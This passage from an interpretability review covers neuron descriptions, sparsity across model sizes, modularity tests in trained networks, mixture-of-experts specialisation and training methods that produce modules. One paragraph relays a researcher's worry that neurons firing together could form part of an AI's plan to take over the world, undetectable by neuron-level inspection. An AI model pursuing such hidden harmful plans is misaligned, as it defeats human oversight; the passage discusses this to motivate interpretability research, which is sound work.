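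The team then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Connections are a better basis for counting a neuron's functions than similarity among the texts that activate it, because they don't depend on what a human reader finds similar.

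AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations that the judge had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

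The 95% figure is limited evidence because random text is easy to rule out. A random passage is very unlikely to be about Colorado, so the vague description "places in the American West" would do almost as well as the right one. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a better test. The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it depends on predicting the activations token by token and measures their effect on the model.

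### Whether larger models are cleaner

The sparsity figures in the technical paper all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary, dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. The number needed rose.

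| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that matter on a given token fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5% in the larger one, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether the larger model is "cleaner" depends on the reader's task, because a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to matter on a given token, but an explanation of what the model does with that token has to cover about twenty times as many neurons.

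The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their procedure from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

Part of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will seem to specialize in code when researchers examine only the tokens that reach them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and has not yet tested the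 claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

### What a neuron contributes

Most of these audits judge a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a vector of output weights. That vector is the same in every context, so only the size and sign of the contribution can change.

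One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" both for questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for questions about the author of one of the Gospels (John). Judged only by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This encouraging result suggests that many descriptions fail because they describe a neuron's input rather than its output. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and, by changing sign, a different one in another.

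In experiments on how models recall facts, researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore understand what each neuron represented and still not know which ones the answer depended on.

### From labels to an explanation

Labelling every neuron does not explain what the network computes. The Othello model, for example, had many readable rules, but there may be no short description of what they do together.

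Nanda makes a similar point about safety. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token. These can form about 41 billion pairs, which is too many for anyone to inspect, and a harmful computation might involve hundreds of neurons at once.

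Cammarata expects the reverse, that understanding will become easier as it accumulates. He compares it to a crossword, in which each answer narrows down the ones that cross it. He thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pick out the parts that matter for a vague concept such as deception, though he calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. The circuits of Arora and colleagues offer some support, because the labels of neighbouring neurons helped the researchers make sense of the path from Dallas to Austin. But that path was short, and the researchers already knew the correct intermediate step.

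The text researchers use to test their descriptions also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a response to both Goodfire publications, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters points out that one reason for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Testing a description on new passages of ordinary web text shows whether it predicts a neuron's activations on familiar kinds of text. But if the neuron has a second mode that only an unusual prompt would trigger, a sample of ordinary text may never reveal it.

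## Do networks trained in the ordinary way divide into modules?

A large network would be easier to understand if it consisted of modules, mostly independent groups of units that researchers could study one at a time. The ordinary training loss has no term that rewards modularity, so researchers have to look for modules in trained networks.

One method treats the weights as a graph and tests whether it divides into clearly separate clusters. Another removes the rest of the network and tests whether the part that remains can still perform a given function. The two methods can give different results for the same network.

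### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each network into a graph in which the points are neurons and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. They scored a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

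Suppose a connection of strength 9 joins neurons A and B, another of strength 9 joins C and D, and one of strength 2 joins A and D. If we group A with B and C with D, each group has a volume of 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If we group A with C and B with D instead, every connection crosses the boundary, and the n-cut is 20/20 + 20/20 = 2, the maximum for two groups.

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside that group. In the example's good division, that share is 10%.

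A low n-cut doesn't prove that training organised the network. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, some groups will be strongly connected even if those weights are placed at random. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and compared each network with 50 shuffled copies of itself.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

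The first networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An algorithm divided each network into 12 groups. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The researchers also pruned the networks, gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero as training continued.

| Training | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
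|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Every network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, but the effect is modest. Even after dropout and pruning, about 70% of a group's connection strength leads outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

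Convolutional networks gave less consistent results. Small ones trained on MNIST were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, and after pruning they were harder. A larger one, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, was reliably easier to divide than its copies only when the researchers combined dropout with pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. All six were easier to divide than nearly all of their 100 shuffled copies, but the difference was sometimes tiny. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185.

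The result also depends on the number of groups. When the researchers divided each of 40 pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, none differed clearly from its shuffled copies. With four, seven or ten groups, nearly all did. These networks therefore had some local grouping but did not divide into two halves.

### Clusters without sub-tasks

Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels to test whether gradient descent produces clusters regardless of what a network learns. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label and were easier to divide than their copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15.

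Clusters therefore formed only when the networks learned something. But the gap for memorised random images was at least as large as the gap for handwritten digits under the same conditions (0.41 against 0.30). Random images have no natural sub-tasks, such as finding a loop or a vertical stroke, so clusters in the wiring are weak evidence that a network has parts with describable functions.

A task with separable parts can still make the clusters clearer. In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 lower than that of the shuffled copies. When both halves always showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was 0.11. But with pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so separable halves made much less difference.

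Daniel Filan's 2024 thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, adds tests of what the groups do. A group counts as important if removing it reduces accuracy more than removing random neurons from the same layer. It counts as coherent if its neurons respond consistently to particular features of the input. One sign of coherence is that removing the group harms accuracy on some categories much more than on others. Some, but not all, of the groups found by clustering were both important and coherent. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, groups based on the neurons' activations rather than their weights were more coherent than random groups unusually often.

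### Neurons as shared wires

Csordás and colleagues object to looking for modules by grouping neurons, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights. They compare neurons to wires because neurons carry information, while the weights do the computing.

A small network illustrates the problem. Suppose one hidden neuron receives two inputs and feeds two outputs, and all four weights are 1. The network has two jobs, copying the first input to the first output and copying the second input to the second output. It does one job at a time, with the other input set to zero. Each job uses its own two weights, so removing one job's weights leaves the other job intact. But all four connections share the hidden neuron. If we group that neuron with the first input and output, the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/2 = 1.33, which is a poor score for two groups.

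Csordás and colleagues therefore searched for modules among the weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps each weight or sets it to zero. The mask's loss combines the error on one sub-task with a penalty for keeping weights, so training tends to remove weights the sub-task does not need. The researchers then tested both the subnetwork the mask kept and the rest of the network on every sub-task.

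In one experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input to specify which one to perform. The sets of weights used for the two operations overlapped most in the layers next to the inputs and outputs and less in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only a feedforward network's addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers in the same test, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

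### Specialisation without reuse

The same masks revealed the two separate adders in the network that added two pairs of numbers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks specialise but tend not to reuse a module when the same job occurs in a different place.

A further experiment made reuse easier by giving the network a new first layer for each new task. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers froze the weights it used. It then learned to recognise digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. The new first layer could have unscrambled the image and passed it to the existing layers, but the network mostly used free weights until they ran out. It shared much more when the researchers initialised the masks to strongly favour weights already in use, so the architecture did permit reuse.

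Language tasks gave a similar result. SCAN is an artificial dataset in which a network translates commands into lists of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on every kind of command, then trained masks on examples that included "jump" only on its own. The resulting subnetworks did badly on the missing combinations. If the networks had used one rule for "twice" with every verb, the masks should have kept it, because the examples still combined other verbs with "twice". The networks apparently had weights for particular combinations of words.

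This inference depends on the mask keeping the mechanism that the full network uses. But the mask is also trained, and that training could select a smaller subnetwork that handles the easier examples and discard part of a more general mechanism.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to test whether a network that learns a combined rule computes its parts separately. In one task, the network saw four images, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could learn separate tests for "inside" and "touching", or memorise what the combination looks like.

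The researchers trained a mask to keep the weights needed for "inside" and ignore "touching". They then tested the subnetwork on problems where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and on problems where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the network computes the two separately, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" problems, and the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" problems. If the network recognises only the combination, neither part should do better on one kind of problem than on the other.

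Most results for two image networks and a small language model, BERT-Small, were consistent with the networks computing different parts of a task separately. BERT-Small's tasks involved grammatical agreement, such as choosing "is" rather than "are" after "the house near the fields". But the evidence varied. In an image network that learned a rule about number and contact, a small separate subnetwork seemed to handle contact, while more of the network was involved in computing number.

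Lepori and colleagues also applied their method to networks with random weights. Three of the patterns they had found in trained networks did not differ significantly from those in the random networks, though the others did. This control is needed because training a mask can make even an untrained network look specialised. Starting from a language model pretrained on ordinary text gave more consistent modules, but pretraining gave no clear benefit for images.

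These findings are compatible with a failure to reuse modules. A network can compute "inside" separately from "touching" and still learn a second "inside" detector for another task. Lepori and colleagues point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched SCAN networks for a general "repeat" operation, but Lepori and colleagues did not test whether one subnetwork serves several tasks either. Many of these networks are partly modular in the sense that their functions are separable, but the evidence is much less favourable to the idea that they use one mechanism for each recurring job.

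### When several tasks share a network

Networks that learn many tasks together sometimes reuse groups of neurons. Neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 neurons on 20 tasks similar to those used with laboratory animals, such as remembering a stimulus or comparing two stimuli. About 15 groups of neurons formed, each active mainly in a subset of the tasks. Removing one group mainly damaged tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Another group was used in tasks that compare stimuli, with or without a delay between them.

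The contrast with the two separate adders may arise because all 20 tasks used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depends mostly on whether tasks have inputs and outputs in common.

The number of groups also depended on the neurons' nonlinear function. The neuroscientists trained networks with 256 combinations of settings. More than 80% of the successful networks with ReLU or softplus formed over five groups, but about 80% of those with tanh or a rectified version of it formed only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. This count includes only groups of individual neurons, so it would miss modules that are rotated relative to the neurons, like those Saha and colleagues recovered from a tanh network.

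Image networks can also divide by task. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues studied convolutional networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. The networks separated into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects, although nothing in the architecture required them to.

### Language and reasoning in large models

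In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test on language models so far. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

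Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in activation by the slope, the basic formula that Arora and colleagues refined. They compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

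To test the estimates, the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the other version of the problem, then measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy within the domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
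| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This is good evidence that the selected neurons are specialised. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the pattern, since problems about people all mention people. Han and colleagues argue against this by showing that GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Part of the effect also remained after they controlled directly for prompt similarity.

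The method is less suited to finding neurons that the domains share. A neuron that detects addition problems responds the same way to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its estimated contribution is close to zero even if the model depends on it heavily. The results therefore describe the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and don't show how the other 99.9% are organised.

Even among the selected neurons, tasks in different domains are not fully separated. An overlap of 12.9% means that two sets of 1,000 neurons have about 229 in common, and 3.0% means about 58. Two sets chosen at random from a million neurons would share about one. Part of this excess could be because the top neurons for all the reasoning domains are concentrated in the same layers.

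The number of modules in a language model also depends on how finely researchers divide it. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used a language model to describe the text that activated each group. With 10 groups, one large group covered algorithmic programming. With 20 groups, the programming group split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions may be useful, but the labels alone don't show that either is the model's natural set of parts.

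### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models are divided from the start, since the router switches each expert on or off as a unit. But the designers usually don't assign subjects to the experts, so training determines which tokens each one processes.

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in human categories. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some studies found experts for broad domains such as biology or coding, while others found that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. The same expert could support both findings. For example, one that receives brackets will look like a coding expert when researchers sort its inputs by subject, because code is full of brackets. Checking whether it also receives brackets in ordinary prose would help to distinguish the two explanations.

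*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that the same "standing committee" of experts serves every domain. It cites early multilingual models in which some experts were used more for particular languages, and later work on general-purpose models in which routing matched human subject categories only weakly.

*RouterInterp* (2026) instead describes each expert as specialising in a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. An expert might handle chemical formulas, football results and Portuguese verbs. The proposed reason, similar to the argument for superposition, is that unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. *RouterInterp* explains each expert using the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router chooses it, then tests whether a language model can predict that choice from the explanation. If it can, the expert's role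 is predictable, but a person needs a list of topics to describe it.

This account seems to conflict with *The Expert Strikes Back*, which reports that experts are closer to having a single meaning than the corresponding layers of dense models. It also reports that the difference grows as the router activates a smaller share of the experts. Both findings could be true if experts in very sparse models each cover fewer topics, but the work on routing is still evidence against each expert handling one broad subject.

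A model's modules may also differ from its experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searches for neurons specialised in a domain both within and across experts. For example, a model could have a medical module without having a medical expert if its neurons for medicine are spread over several experts that also do other work.

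## What makes training produce modules?

A task can have many solutions that perform equally well, and usually only a few are modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* describes how simulated evolution soon drifts to a non-modular design even when it starts from a modular one, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one almost always improves performance. Researchers have therefore looked for pressures other than performance that could create and preserve modules.

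### Goals that change

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks under what biologists call modularly varying goals, where the overall goal keeps changing but the subproblems stay the same. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) describes a standard test with an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each half of the retina has certain patterns that count as objects. Under one goal, the network must report whether both halves contain an object, and under the other, whether either half does.

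Suppose one neuron outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another does the same for the right. A final neuron adds the two outputs and a constant b, and answers yes if the total is positive. With b = −1, it answers yes only when both sides contain an object. With b = 1, one object is enough. This network can switch between these goals by changing only b, whereas a network that mixes information from the two sides may need many changes at once. Modular networks therefore have an advantage each time the goal changes.

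When the goal stayed fixed in the earlier experiments, evolution produced non-modular networks that adapted more slowly to new goals. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that changing goals produce modularity only at certain frequencies of change, and can fail to do so in other types of network. It adds that nobody knows how to design training problems for artificial networks that vary in this way. Ordinary training is closer to a fixed goal, because the examples differ from step to step but all come from the same mixture.

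### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a by-product of selection for fewer, shorter connections. They evolved networks with at most 14 hidden neurons on the retina task and kept the goal fixed. In some runs, they selected networks only for correct answers. In others, they also selected for a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, although they applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

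Q measures modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 in networks evolved with a penalty on connections and 0.18 in those evolved without it. The most modular division of the network separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of runs with the penalty and in none without it.

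A separate search helped to explain the result by finding networks with perfect scores at many levels of connection cost and modularity, of which those with the lowest cost were modular. Selecting for performance alone therefore did not favour modular networks over densely connected ones, but adding the connection cost did. The median network evolved with the cost also answered every case correctly, compared with 98% without it, possibly because it had fewer connections to adjust.

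These networks also adapted quickly when the goal changed, although selection had never rewarded that ability. Switching from "both sides" to "either side" took a median of 3 generations with the cost and 65 without it. Combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than the cost alone.

Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, gave similar results. However, making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules, so selecting for networks with a lower penalty was essential.

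In another control, the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task. A connection cost can therefore produce clusters in the wiring that do not correspond to separate subproblems.

### Making long connections expensive

Clune and colleagues mention an older study in which a learning algorithm produced more modularity when it also minimised connection length, but the effect did not recur with other learning algorithms. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, returned to the idea with modern gradient descent. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position in space and minimises

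L = L(task) + λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term covers the biases. In the simplest version, the distance is the horizontal offset between the neurons plus a fixed gap between layers. Without the offset, this is an ordinary penalty on the absolute weights.

A network that computes a+b and c+d shows how the penalty separates two tasks. Suppose the four input neurons are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between layers is 0.1, and each sum has its own hidden neuron with two input weights of 1. If the inputs are in the order a, c, b, d, the two inputs to each sum are two places apart, so a hidden neuron anywhere between them has connections with a combined horizontal length of 2. The penalty on the first layer is then 2 + 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4, before we multiply by λ. Swapping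 b and c puts the inputs to each sum one place apart and reduces the penalty to 2.4. The outputs stay the same, so the network can reduce its total loss by moving the two sums apart.

The distance penalty also discourages mixing the sums within a neuron, as the total-and-difference network does. If that network's hidden neurons compute (a+b+c+d)/2 and (a+b−c−d)/2, the absolute weights in the first layer still add up to 4, so an ordinary penalty on that layer would not change. But each hidden neuron now connects to all four inputs, so even with the best placement, the distance penalty is 4.4 instead of 2.4.

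Gradient descent changes weights gradually and can leave a neuron stuck in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues therefore also swap the positions of neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, whenever this reduces the penalty.

They tested the method on two independent formulas:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. Its loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. When three outputs needed overlapping sums of x₁², x₂² and x₃², one layer had three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. A penalty on connections can therefore encourage reuse as well as separation, at least when the shared quantities come from the same inputs.

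Modules with separate wiring could not always work alone. A network trained on addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules and reached 100% accuracy, but removing any one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but losing one voter should not usually change the result of a majority vote. More likely, the modules resemble the circles in other modular-addition networks, which identify the answer only in combination.

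*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether the method makes circuits easier to find in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Nainani used an automatic search to look for the neurons that detect closed loops, then measured how far this circuit's output scores differed from the full network's. The difference was 8.9 for an ordinary network, 2.3 with a plain penalty on absolute weights and 1.3 with the full method. For a circuit that detects straight lines, the plain penalty did about as well as the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer connections. Their arrangement contributed less, and less consistently. Swapping neurons increased the memory needed for training by about half.

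### The cost of activity

Neurons in a brain use energy to fire, and their firing rates can't be negative. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves that, in a simple linear setting, these two constraints lead each neuron to represent a single factor.

We can see why by encoding two independent factors, x and y, that each vary evenly between −1 and 1. With separate neurons, the activities are x + 1 and y + 1, where the constant keeps them from going below zero. With mixed neurons, they are (x + y)/√2 + √2 and (x − y)/√2 + √2. The mixed neurons need a larger constant because x + y and x − y can each be as low as −2. Both codes carry the same information and vary by the same amount. But if energy is the average squared activity, the separate neurons use 2.67 units in total and the mixed neurons use 4.67.

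The result still holds when the network receives only linear mixtures of the factors. The most energy-efficient non-negative code that predicts the data represents different factors with different neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* also reports simulations in which nonlinear networks with several layers show the same tendency.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) argues that modularity depends on which combinations of values can occur, and that independence is not essential. In the example, the mixed neurons use a lot of energy because x and y can both reach −1 at once. If such combinations never occur, the mixed neurons need a smaller constant. The table gives the energy for three ranges, assuming all allowed combinations are equally likely.

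| Allowed combinations of x and y | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Square: every combination from −1 to 1 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Disc: x² + y² at most 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Diamond: \|x\| + \|y\| at most 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The two factors are uncorrelated in all three cases, but separate neurons are more efficient only for the square. They remain more efficient when x and y are correlated, as long as every pair of extreme values still occurs occasionally, because these mixed neurons then still need the larger constant. In a real network, the boundary is probably less sharp, because a ReLU could cut off a very rare combination with only a small error.

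The disc also shows how this theory fits with Locatello and colleagues' result that unlabelled data cannot identify independent Gaussian factors. The joint distribution of two such factors with equal variance has no corners and looks the same under every rotation, so the energy penalty is also the same for every rotation.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* shows the effect of the constraints in networks that learn a "what" task and a "where" task together. Networks with ReLU neurons and a penalty on squared weights and activities formed two groups of neurons, one for each task. Without the constraints, each neuron responded to both tasks. The theory may also help explain why Saha and colleagues found more specialised neurons with softplus, whose outputs are always positive, than with tanh, whose outputs can be negative.

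*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same theory to explain why the brain has distinct cell types, such as the grid cells that help animals navigate. In its account, individual neurons specialise because non-negative activity makes rotated codes less efficient. Similar neurons group together because some constraints differ from neuron to neuron, so it matters which neuron does which job. Distance in Brain-Inspired Modular Training is one such constraint.

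### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are also noisy, and their noise tends to increase with their firing rate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) added this kind of noise to artificial networks. Each network had to apply a different nonlinear function to each of four input numbers. It had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, fully connected at the start.

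The variance of the noise in a neuron with activity h was proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the noise level did not depend on the neuron's activity, and the trained networks mixed the four inputs. The networks divided into four modules with α = 1, which resembles the Poisson statistics of some real neurons, and with α = 2.

For one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues show that the noise adds an average squared error of

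ΔL = σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise and the sum covers every weight w leaving a hidden neuron with activity h. When α = 0, this is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, much like ordinary weight decay. In the example with two factors, the separate and mixed codes both have squared output weights that add up to 2, so constant noise cannot distinguish them. When α = 2, the extra error is 2.67σ² for separate neurons and 4.67σ² for mixed ones, the same figures as for energy.

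The example also suggests why a linear network without biases stayed mixed even with α = 2. Its activities can be negative, so neither code needs a constant, and the extra error is the same for both.

Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and trained with the formula as a penalty, which also produced modules. A penalty on activity alone did too, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The network could also separate mixed inputs. When two of the four functions needed a rotated combination of the inputs, the first layer performed the rotation and the later layers had four modules. When the rotation came after the functions, the network kept four modules until its last layer.

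Modular wiring did not require strictly non-negative outputs, since these networks used a variant of ReLU that lets a tenth of each negative value through. Non-negativity was not sufficient either, since sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, produced less modular wiring than ReLU under the same penalty. The researchers attribute this to the sigmoid flattening out at high inputs.

The method has two drawbacks. Stronger noise made the wiring more modular but increased the error on test data. The number of training examples needed for modules to form also grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. To learn that an output depends only on x₁, a network needs examples across the whole range of inputs showing that changing the others makes no difference. Qian and colleagues estimate that D inputs require roughly D × mᴰ examples, where m is the number needed for one.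 With m = 10, this gives about 200 examples for two inputs, 40,000 for four and 800 million for eight. A designer who already knew how the task divides could train separate networks on far fewer examples.

With enough data, networks trained with the penalty coped better with noise than those trained with ordinary weight decay. But the study's best generalisation came from networks that the researchers built with separate modules and trained without the penalty. These networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign, then usually predicted it correctly when the signs differed. Fully connected networks did much worse. In 2 or 3 of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere. The experiment shows that modules can help with a problem that divides in the same way, but it does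 not show that training with noise gives the same benefit.

### Sparse weights in a shared network

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether penalising weights alone would separate a network's tasks. Their main networks took two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and computed a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) at the same time. To find the part responsible for one task, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured the effect on that task's output. They then removed all but roughly the most influential quarter of each layer's weights.

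A penalty on absolute weights produced small subnetworks that did their own task well and the other tasks worse, while a penalty on squared weights produced larger, less specialised ones. The specialisation was mostly in the deeper layers. The deepest hidden layer scored 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 with none, on a measure that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on one task. The first hidden layer changed much less and was still used for several tasks.

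The subnetworks could also work in new combinations. The researchers used the addition subnetwork to compute a+b, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed these digits and a to the multiplication subnetwork. With stronger penalties, this sequence computed a(a+b) at least as accurately as the original network. This is good evidence that the subnetworks contain reusable operations, but the researchers supplied the connection between them. Csordás and colleagues had suggested that reuse is difficult because this kind of routing is hard to learn.

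Sparse weights do not always produce modules. Qian and colleagues found that penalising absolute weights in a small linear network left few connections but no modules. Shi and colleagues chose the tasks in advance and gave each one its own outputs, so their method could find weights specialised for a task even where the network as a whole did not divide into modules.

### Rewarding separation directly

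Researchers can also make modularity part of the training objective. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into groups and calculate

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the usual loss minus λC. If half the weights in a matrix lie inside groups and have size 3, and the other half cross between groups and have size 1, C is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In a normally trained image network, the best two-group division the researchers found gave C = 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

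With the added reward, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly while its groups became completely separate. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small and increased the separation in its MLP layers.

The groups were arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, so the reward specified the boundaries between groups but not what each group should do. Golechha and colleagues reported that the groups specialised in different image categories. However, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* says that a later version of their work found that the groups did not reliably specialise more than those in ordinary networks.

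*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* therefore rewards differences in how a network uses its groups, without restricting the weights between them. For each image, the network keeps the group with the strongest total response on and sets the others to zero. The loss includes two terms that don't use the image labels. One encourages a clear winner for each image, and the other encourages all the groups to win equally often. Without the second term, a group with a small early lead would receive more training, win more often and eventually take over.

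The main experiment used 100 categories of photographs and four groups in one layer. The researchers measured how much information the choice of group gives about the category. The maximum with four groups is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

| Training | Accuracy | Information about the category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 nats |
| Clusterability reward | 57.7% | 0.05 nats |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 nats |

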